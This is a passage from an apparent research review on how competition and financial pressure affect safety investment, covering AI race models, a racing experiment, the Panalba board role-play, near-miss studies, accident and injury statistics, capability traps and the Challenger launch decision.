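Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is over 90% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the losses, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that difference. The average is about 65% across the two orders, removing the contest first or making the labs count all the losses first. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the losses effectively triples the weight it gives to every private gain, including its chance of the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest accounts for 69% of the difference when done first and 44% on average.

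After 69 months each lab has almost 3,000 times as much computing power as it started with, so even a research share of 0.06% is not a complete halt. A less extreme rule, which could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, would use 7.7% for research and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

These results depend on scenario assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it is not evidence that the real contest is that strong. At half the strength, labs would put only 8% into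 research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

No contest strength produces the assumed race if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a scenario that assumes a full-speed takeoff.

In Gan's main model, labs can't change their safety spending. When he raises it from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power, the labs put the other 75% into capability research, because safety knowledge has made speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also controlled speed. He therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

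One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals' research falls from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible promise to slow down, since they expect rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals might speed up slightly in response to a small cut if the prize were small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

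### Restraint without a regulator

If firms can watch each other, each can also go slowly for as long as the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when this works for two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. There is no danger until one firm's technology gets ahead of that research, after which both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

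To see how the decision works, suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by about 5%. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are, and there are three possibilities:

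- **Below 5% a year**, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk, so pacing can't last.
- **Between 5% and 10%**, both firms prefer pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up half the 20% growth that its own development brings, or 10 percentage points, to avoid a smaller risk. If each expects the other to race, both will race.
- **Above 10%**, constant racing can't last. A firm slightly ahead would rather slow down, even if its rival never does, because it can remove the risk until the rival catches up.

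Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it advances at 80% of the firms' top speed, firms give up much less growth by pacing themselves, and the two limits fall to 2% and 4%.

In the middle range, firms can keep each other pacing if each goes slowly as long as its rival does and threatens to race permanently once the rival breaks away. But if firms can hide their latest systems until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 15% and a 6% yearly risk, pacing lasts only if firms learn of each other's progress within about two years. At a 5.5% risk, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside firms could shorten the delay.

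This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and his colleagues that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's position only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can keep adjusting, they can also use that knowledge to detect and punish a rival that speeds up. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help when firms expect to compete for years than when the race is about to end.

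Firms in this model protect only their own profits. In the example above, they would choose to race at a 4% yearly risk of disaster, or about a one-in-three chance over ten years. Others who would suffer in the disaster might reasonably object. The model also has only two firms and leaves out the cost of safety research. It can explain why firms might slow down, as the head of Anthropic urged in September 2026, but not how much they would spend on making their systems safer.

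### When a safer product wins customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that sell ordinary products and use AI to make them more cheaply. For example, several travel agencies might rent a language model from the same supplier to answer customers' questions. If the model gives an agency's customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

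An agency with fewer errors has lower costs per booking, so it can sell more bookings, and its rivals then sell fewer. The bookings it takes from them are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the race models, firms overinvest in speed for a similar reason, since part of their gain comes from their rivals.

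How far agencies' investment exceeds the level that would maximise their combined profit depends on the market. Suppose their services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling safety training halves the cost of errors. If the investment of each of two agencies is indexed at 100, the level that would maximise their combined profit is about 77. With five agencies, each invests about 80, while the level that would maximise combined profit falls to about 42.

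Competition widens the gap between what firms spend and what would maximise their combined profit, but each firm spends less when there are five than when there are two. With more rivals, each has fewer sales and lower profits, so it gains less from reducing its errors. Industry profit is also a poor measure of whether firms spend enough, because it leaves out customers' gains from cheaper bookings. When those gains are counted, the best level of spending is about 107 with two agencies and 73 with five, so two agencies invest too little and five slightly too much. These figures still leave out the harm that errors do to customers.

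The supplier may also invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Its safety work improves the model for every agency, but it has to negotiate the price with each one separately. Suppose it could spend $1 million on training that would save ten agencies $150,000 each. If it can negotiate for only half of their savings, it would receive $750,000, so it does not do the work. The agencies would be willing to pay the full cost between them, but they cannot arrange this through separate negotiations.

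Tsoy limits these results to everyday errors that more training reduces in a predictable way, and excludes catastrophes. The model also assumes that AI doesn't allow one firm to drive the others out of the market. Without that assumption, the agencies could race to be first.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for frontier developers. It argues that fierce competition should lead them to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it expects firms to neglect catastrophic risks when they are under pressure to grow quickly, and cites the growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those stories fit the theory, although firms might also rush tests for other reasons.

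### What decides the direction

Whether competition raises or lowers safety spending depends mostly on what the spending is for. A company might sell payments agents to firms like the wholesaler. If its agent pays invoices twice, the wholesaler will probably notice within weeks and can change supplier. The company can also release the agent now and keep improving its accuracy, so the work costs money but causes little delay. Competition should increase this kind of spending, unless there are so many rivals that none of them earns enough to pay for it.

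Now suppose the agent has a flaw that could make it empty thousands of customers' accounts on the same day, but probably won't for decades. Customers can't tell whether the company has looked for such a flaw, and looking for it properly would delay the release by three months. If a rival's agent fails in this way first, banks may block every company's agents, including those that were properly checked. Competition should reduce spending on such checks, especially if a three-month lead would win customers for good. If customers can switch easily, a short delay costs the company much less.

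A single company can face both situations at once, so its total safety budget may be misleading. It could hire more people to correct everyday errors while cutting the tests that might reveal a risk of disaster.

Several things could weaken the pressure to cut those tests. If a rule required every supplier to run them, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so. Even without a rule, suppliers might keep running the tests if each could see what the others were doing and a disaster would cost them enough in future profits. And if customers could see reliable test results for rare failures, suppliers would have a reason to compete on those results as well.

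## Experiments on choices between speed and safety

The economic models above assume that firms make whichever choice pays best, and experiments can test whether people do. This section covers experiments on pressure from a rival, harm to other people, and near misses that make a danger feel smaller.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online participants to play rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more for that round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won £2, and players who tied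 got £1 each.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the money. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but players who lost the race did not.

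The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round, according to the paper's payoff formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £2.19 | £1.22 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.97 | £0.54 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.24 | £0.14 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe pays better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole game does best by matching the rival, and both earn most if both stay Safe. But players can also mix the two moves, which makes Safe play hard to sustain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win by choosing Unsafe in just one of nine rounds. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect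 to earn £1.99.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

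This doesn't show that people ignore risk. A player who wins by a single Unsafe move in nine rounds has a 7% chance of a setback under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum, so for someone hoping to win narrowly, the two versions are more alike than they seem. In a 10% version that the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of decisions. That difference is only just statistically significant and disappears in the analysis that adjusts for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, as 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

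### Copying the rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Results found this way are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest version of the main analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 65%.

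In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds are only 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure therefore probably comes from some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout the race. Even so, following the rival makes sense in this game because a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

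The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. Each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), for example from a 50% chance to 43%. But this holds only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it stops being significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the same coefficients imply that a bigger lead slightly raises the odds of another Unsafe move. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the players in the lead may partly be those who prefer to play that way. That preference could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the experiment can't separate the two.

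Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which players imitate successful strategies, such as copying the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad pattern of results, but the researchers chose those strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match is not independent evidence for the model.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so without a comparison group of players who developed the technology alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Each Unsafe round paid better, which would have tempted a lone player too. Only the player who had taken the risk lost winnings in a setback. Players chose Unsafe in more than half of their moves even when their own winnings were at stake, so they might take at least as much risk when other people would bear the loss, but this experiment didn't test that.

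### The board of a drug company

J. Scott Armstrong, a professor at the Wharton business school, studied a decision in which most of the harm fell on customers. In the 1960s, the American company Upjohn sold an antibiotic called Panalba. According to his account of the case, the drug caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and rival drugs offered the same benefits at about the same price without serious side effects. In 1969, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban Panalba.

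Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, turned this into a role-play. Groups acted as Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to choose one of five options. Almost 2,000 people in ten countries took part, mostly management students but also managers on executive courses. Armstrong invented the financial estimates below to make the conflict clear.

| Option | Loss to shareholders | Loss to customers | Loss to employees | Total loss |
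|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the drug at once | $20.0 million | $0 | $2.0 million | $22.0 million |
| Stop making it but sell the stock | $13.0 million | $13.6 million | $1.8 million | $28.4 million |
| Stop promoting it | $12.0 million | $16.8 million | $1.2 million | $30.0 million |
| Keep selling until the ban | $11.0 million | $19.6 million | $1.0 million | $31.6 million |
| Keep selling and fight the ban | $4.0 million | $33.8 million | $0.2 million | $38.0 million |

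Fighting the ban saves shareholders $16 million compared with a recall, but costs customers $33.8 million in deaths and illnesses for which they receive no compensation. Because this cost is an externality, a board that cares only about shareholders should fight the ban even if it judges every risk correctly.

Armstrong varied what he told the boards about their duty. He reported the three middle options together.

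| Instructions to the board | Groups | Recalled the drug | Chose a middle option | Fought the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about its duty | 57 | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Serve the shareholders | 41 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Serve everyone with a stake in the firm | 57 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Members represent customers, employees, suppliers and the community | 59 | 29% | 49% | 22% |

Boards with no stated duty acted almost exactly like boards that Armstrong had told to serve shareholders. Few participants seem to have wanted this in principle. Of the 268 Armstrong asked before the exercise, 76% said that as managers they would take responsibility for all the groups a firm affects. He also gave 71 people a questionnaire describing Upjohn's real decision to fight the ban. Of these, 97% called the decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said that as chairman they would have done the same.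 The questionnaire involved neither a role nor a group discussion, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two made the difference. But it is a good reason to distrust what people say they would do in a manager's place.

The boards in the last two rows of the table saw estimates of everyone's losses, and were also either told of a wider duty or joined by representatives of other groups. Armstrong tested the estimates separately on boards with no stated duty. The 24 that saw everyone's losses did no better than the 30 that saw only the shareholders' losses, and if anything did slightly worse. He concluded that a wider duty didn't help on its own either, though he gave no separate figures for that. If he is right, a company that only adds outsiders' losses to its board papers may change very little, because directors also have to believe that those losses are their responsibility.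 Even then, most of the boards in his experiment looked for a compromise and kept selling a drug that they knew was killing people.

The materials pushed participants towards fighting the ban. Three of the seven directors on the ordinary board began the meeting in favour of the drug, and the president arrived with a lawyer's plan to obtain a court order from a judge he knew personally. According to the background notes, bad publicity was extremely unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products, so participants lacked one of the main reasons a real company would have to hold back. When Armstrong added representatives of customers and other groups, he also removed two of the drug's three supporters. Their removal can't explain the whole improvement, because boards that kept the original seven roles but had a wider duty fought the ban about as rarely.

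Participants might also have guessed what the researcher wanted and acted accordingly. Armstrong surveyed 32 of them after the role-play, and 90% could not guess that it concerned social irresponsibility. Thirty-three people ran the sessions over five years, and groups run by Armstrong made much the same decisions as groups run by others. These checks make the problem less likely, but they all come from Armstrong's own study and do not replace an independent replication.

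### Lucky escapes

The Panalba boards had an estimate of how many people the drug was killing, but a manager who deploys an autonomous system usually has to judge the danger from a few incidents, most of which turn out all right. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examines how people respond when luck prevents a failure.

In a first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but gave a significantly different rating after a failure. A manager who takes a bad risk and gets lucky can therefore expect about the same credit as one who was careful, and has little reason to act differently next time.

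Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about a near miss. Across these experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options because the situation felt less dangerous.

To see why this can be a mistake, suppose the wholesaler's agent sends $2 million to a fraudster, and the money comes back only because the fraudster happened to close the account the day before. Until then, the manager had thought the yearly chance of the agent misdirecting a large payment was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Such an error would cost the firm the money nine times out of ten, so the manager's estimate of the yearly chance of a costly failure was about 5%.

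The manager now knows that the agent made the error and that the money came back. The error is ten times as likely if the agent is the riskier kind, so the manager should become 91% sure that it is. The money came back by luck, so its return is no evidence that the agent is safe. The manager's estimate of the chance of a costly failure next year should therefore rise from 5% to 8.3%.

Suppose the manager records only that the firm lost no money this year. A year without a loss is slightly more likely with the safer agent (99.1%) than with the riskier one (91%), so the estimated probability that the firm has the riskier agent falls to 4.8%. The manager's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the most informative event, which is that the agent sent money to the wrong people. After several such years, the manager could become quite confident in the agent even though it has repeatedly made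 this mistake.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so this error may not have been in participants' calculations. They suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, though they describe this as speculation. On this account, a manager could correctly tell the board that the risk is 5% and still act as if it were smaller, so better statistics alone might not help much.

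Feeling safer after a narrow escape can be rational. If a machine survives a stress that engineers expected to break it, it may be stronger than they thought. The manager has to ask whether whatever prevented the harm will still be there next time. A bank's transfer limit will still be in place for the next fraudulent payment, but the bank can't count on the fraudster's account being closed again.

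A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined why near misses lead sometimes to complacency and sometimes to action, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. They found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A firm can therefore influence how people respond to an incident by how it describes it. For example, "The agent paid a fraudster, and we were lucky to get the money back" is a better record than "payment recovered, no loss".

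The same mistake can happen outside the laboratory. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* recounts that falling foam led to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster.

### From participants to real boards

The participants in these experiments had no jobs at stake, and Armstrong's boards had no lawyers to warn them about lawsuits and no time to order another study. Real directors may therefore be more careful, although those with large shareholdings may be less so, since they have far more to gain from a profitable product than a student does from winning a role-play.

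Lack of experience probably doesn't explain the results. NASA staff judged the lucky manager much as students did. In the Panalba groups with no stated duty, 73% of the groups from advanced management courses fought the ban, compared with 81% of the younger groups. But only 15 groups came from those courses, so the true figure for such groups could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

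Armstrong's experiment gives good evidence that redefining a board's duty and showing it everyone's losses can change its decision, because he varied these while keeping the case the same. It can't be used to estimate how many real boards would keep selling a deadly product, because his 79% figure depends on the roles he wrote and the case he picked. Upjohn's actual board also fought the ban, but Armstrong built the exercise around that decision, so the match is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new case.

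The experiments are least informative about losses that occur years later. The race took minutes, and in the Panalba experiment the deaths were already happening. No participant had to pay now for a safeguard against a failure that would happen after they had left the company, or decide how much freedom to give an AI agent. A test closer to those decisions would give finance managers a working payments agent for several months, let them choose which payments it could make without approval, and vary whether they or someone else bore the losses from its mistakes.

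## Accident statistics and field studies of firms under pressure

Accident and injury records come from companies whose managers had real money and careers at stake, so the records can help show whether firms cut safety when money or time is short. Researchers usually have to infer the cuts from the accidents, because most companies don't track what they spend on safety.

### Airline profits and accidents

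Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because the cost of an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and industry-wide changes from year to year.

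An airline profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident per four million departures. The estimate is imprecise. If profit made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 7% of the time.

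Profitable airlines might be safer because good managers improve both profits and safety. To test this, Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, and the estimated link between profit and safety became stronger and more precise. This rules out lasting differences between airlines as the explanation, but not changes within an airline, such as new management that damages profits first and safety later. Rose also had no usable data on maintenance or training, so she couldn't show that less profitable airlines spent less on either.

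The link seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same rise in margin was associated with about 19% fewer accidents at the smallest carriers and no clear change at the six largest. She suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Reports of less serious incidents show a similar pattern for small and medium-sized airlines, but airlines report many of these themselves, so careful airlines can have more incidents on record than careless ones.

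Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that an airline about to miss its target narrowly can reach it by trimming costs. An airline far below its target can't close the gap that way, and one far above has no need to.

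### Just meeting the forecast

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for the same kind of pressure in publicly traded companies. Analysts publish earnings forecasts for these companies, and narrowly missing one can be expensive. Caskey and Ozel cite eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

Caskey and Ozel picked out firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since earlier research suggests that such firms are more likely to have pushed up their earnings to reach it. They matched 868 firms to more than 35,000 yearly injury records that workplaces sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives median injury rates of 4.24 per 100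 employees in firms that just met the forecast and 3.69 in the others. Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%.

They also found signs of why this happens. Among firms that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the firm had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Employees who work faster skip precautions, and those who work longer hours get tired.

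The main weakness is that firms which just meet a forecast may differ from the rest in other ways. Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have high injury rates, which suggests that the pattern isn't explained by busy years both raising earnings and exhausting workers. It is harder to rule out that industries with more physical work have the steadiest earnings, which are the easiest to forecast closely. After the researchers' adjustments, a difference of between 5% and 15% remains, though the adjustments may not account for every difference between the firms.

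The link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more. UCLA Anderson Review reports that among firms that just met the forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for injury insurance. They were also lower at firms that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers probably responded to the costs they could see, since these costs should have made little difference if managers had been unable to prevent the injuries.

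### Debt, cash and injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) asked whether firms that are short of money have more injuries. They used 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 American firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate at its workplaces the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, the increase was 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the firms probably hadn't borrowed because of the cost of injuries.

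Something else, such as rapid growth, could still raise both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, for example, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for firms that had such profits. The researchers compared injuries at these firms' workplaces before and after the change with injuries at similar workplaces whose owners had no foreign profits.

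| Event | Firms affected | Measured change in injuries | Scaled to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 | Firms with foreign profits gained cash | About 2% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Firms with large debts falling due lost cash | About 3% more | 11.9% more |
| Doubling of the oil price | Oil companies' other businesses gained cash | About 2% fewer | 8.4% fewer |

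The final column, which Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise, depends on their estimates of how much cash each event added or removed. The measured changes are much smaller, and each test has a weakness. The oil test uses only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 oil companies. In the credit crisis test, injuries in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis began. The tax result is not statistically significant in one of two analyses that compare workplaces only within the same industry. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a single hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events, which seems fairly unlikely.

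Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study's sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when lenders gained control of firms that had broken the terms of their loans.

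Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each injury costs the firm about $99,000 through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. The figure is rough, since badly run firms probably have both more injuries and lower value. But if it is roughly right, injuries were expensive for the firms too, so losses that fall on others can't fully explain the cuts. A firm that badly needs cash this year may turn down safety spending that would pay for itself later, just as the firm with a 20% discount rate turned down the $4 million safeguard.

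### Coal mines under new owners

Most workplace injuries are sprains, falls and cuts, but the losses from autonomous systems that matter most here are rarer and larger. A closer comparison comes from *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), which followed 4,257 American coal mines and compared each mine before and after it came under the ownership of a company listed on the stock market. Government inspectors record how likely each safety violation is to cause an accident, so the researchers could separate the violations likely to cause one from those unlikely to.

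After the change of ownership, violations that were unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%. Gilje and Wittry found no evidence of an increase in the hazards most likely to cause one, but they report a fourfold rise in deaths relative to the sample average. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, a gain worth about $3.2 million a year to an average mine if wages and hours stayed the same. The listed companies seem to have increased output partly by accepting a higher risk of rare, severe accidents.

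All of these effects occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think shareholders who don't run the mine can't tell whether poor profits are due to low prices or bad management, so managers try hardest to raise output when prices fall. This resembles Stein's model, in which managers skip useful investments because investors can't observe those investments.

The study has not been peer-reviewed, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed. Listed companies also choose which mines to buy, and may favour those with room to expand. Gilje and Wittry found no change in safety or output before the sales, which makes such selection less likely, but deaths are so rare that the fourfold figure is uncertain.

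Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied the opposite change, in which private-equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and take them off the stock market. After 244 such purchases, injuries fell by between 11.1% and 15.0%. They fell less where the buyers had borrowed more, which fits the earlier result on debt. Managers told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely, so relief from quarterly forecasts may be only part of the explanation.

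Attention from the stock market doesn't always harm safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. Gilje and Wittry also cite research on a US law that required listed mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved after the law took effect, and output per worker fell.

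### The capability trap

The statistics link pressure to accidents, but they show little of what happens inside a firm between the two. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, explain this in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), drawing on case studies of companies trying to improve their factories and product development.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, a firm's output depends on how much time people spend working and how well its equipment and methods perform. Managers who need more output can ask people to work harder, which helps immediately, or improve the equipment and methods, which takes time away from production now but helps later. Under pressure, people also take shortcuts, and maintenance is easy to postpone because the machines will still run tomorrow. Output rises immediately, but the machines then deteriorate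 and break down more often, and repairs take up the time staff would have spent on maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

A hypothetical factory has 2,000 staff hours a month, and each hour of production makes one unit. Twenty new faults appear in its machines every month. Removing a fault for good takes ten hours of maintenance, while each fault left in place causes breakdowns that take five hours a month to repair. The factory starts with 80 faults and spends 200 hours a month on maintenance, just enough to keep the number steady. Repairs take another 400 hours, which leaves enough time to make 1,400 units a month.

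In month 1, the manager halves maintenance. After that, the manager prioritises keeping output at its old level of 1,400 and gives maintenance whatever time is left, up to 100 hours.

| Month | Faults at start | Repair hours | Maintenance hours | Units made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 | 400 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 80 | 400 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 90 | 450 | 100 | 1,450 |
| 3 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 1,400 |
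| 4 | 110 | 550 | 50 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 125 | 625 | 0 | 1,375 |
| 6 | 145 | 725 | 0 | 1,275 |

Over these six months the factory makes 8,400 units, the same as it would have made without the cut. A half-year report would show no harm, although the factory now has 165 faults, more than twice as many as at the start. A manager promoted after month 3 would leave with a record of higher output and pass the faults to a successor.

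Suppose the successor puts 400 hours a month into maintenance from month 7.

| Month | Units made with no maintenance | Units made with 400 hours of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,175 | 775 |
| 8 | 1,075 | 875 |
| 9 | 975 | 975 |
| 10 | 875 | 1,075 |
| 11 | 775 | 1,175 |

By month 12, the successor can return to the usual 200 hours of maintenance and make 1,475 units, compared with 675 if maintenance had not been restored. But for the first two months, the successor's results are much worse than if the neglect had continued, and a board that reviewed them in month 8 might well reverse the decision. The factory would have lost much less output by acting sooner. If it had put 400 hours into maintenance in month 4, output would have fallen only to 1,050 and recovered by month 6.

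Managers may also mistake the cause of falling output. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors* (2002), Repenning and Sterman followed two improvement programmes at one American company. The manufacturing programme, where people could see results fairly quickly, succeeded, but the product development programme, where results took much longer, largely failed. Managers who can see output falling but not the problems building up tend to blame the staff and press them harder. Staff respond with shortcuts, output rises for a while, and the managers conclude that they were right to blame the staff.

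Firms fall into the trap only when they have little spare time, faults accumulate out of sight, and they habitually put repairs ahead of prevention. A firm can avoid it by setting a minimum number of maintenance hours and accepting lower output in a bad month. Firms caught in the trap may spend more on maintenance than their competitors. In *Business Dynamics* (2000), Sterman describes how the chemical company DuPont found that it spent more on maintenance than the best firms in its industry while its plants ran less reliably, because so much of the money went on repairs after breakdowns.

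### How a warning becomes normal

People in the factory at least know that they have postponed maintenance, but the engineers and managers studied by the sociologist Diane Vaughan believed they were dealing with a danger properly. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the rocket boosters because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed in the cold. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings.

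Vaughan began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) suspecting that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. After years of work on documents and interviews, she concluded that they had mostly followed NASA's safety rules and thought the shuttle was safe to fly.

The designers had expected no damage to the rings. When the second shuttle flight came back with a damaged ring in 1981, engineers judged from tests that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and it became part of the standard for judging the next case. Later flights brought worse damage, and each time the engineers found technical reasons to accept it. Senior managers saw summaries that presented the problem as under control. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to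 accept something its own standards had ruled out.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below 12°C. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice. Because many earlier flights had returned safely with damaged rings, the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe.

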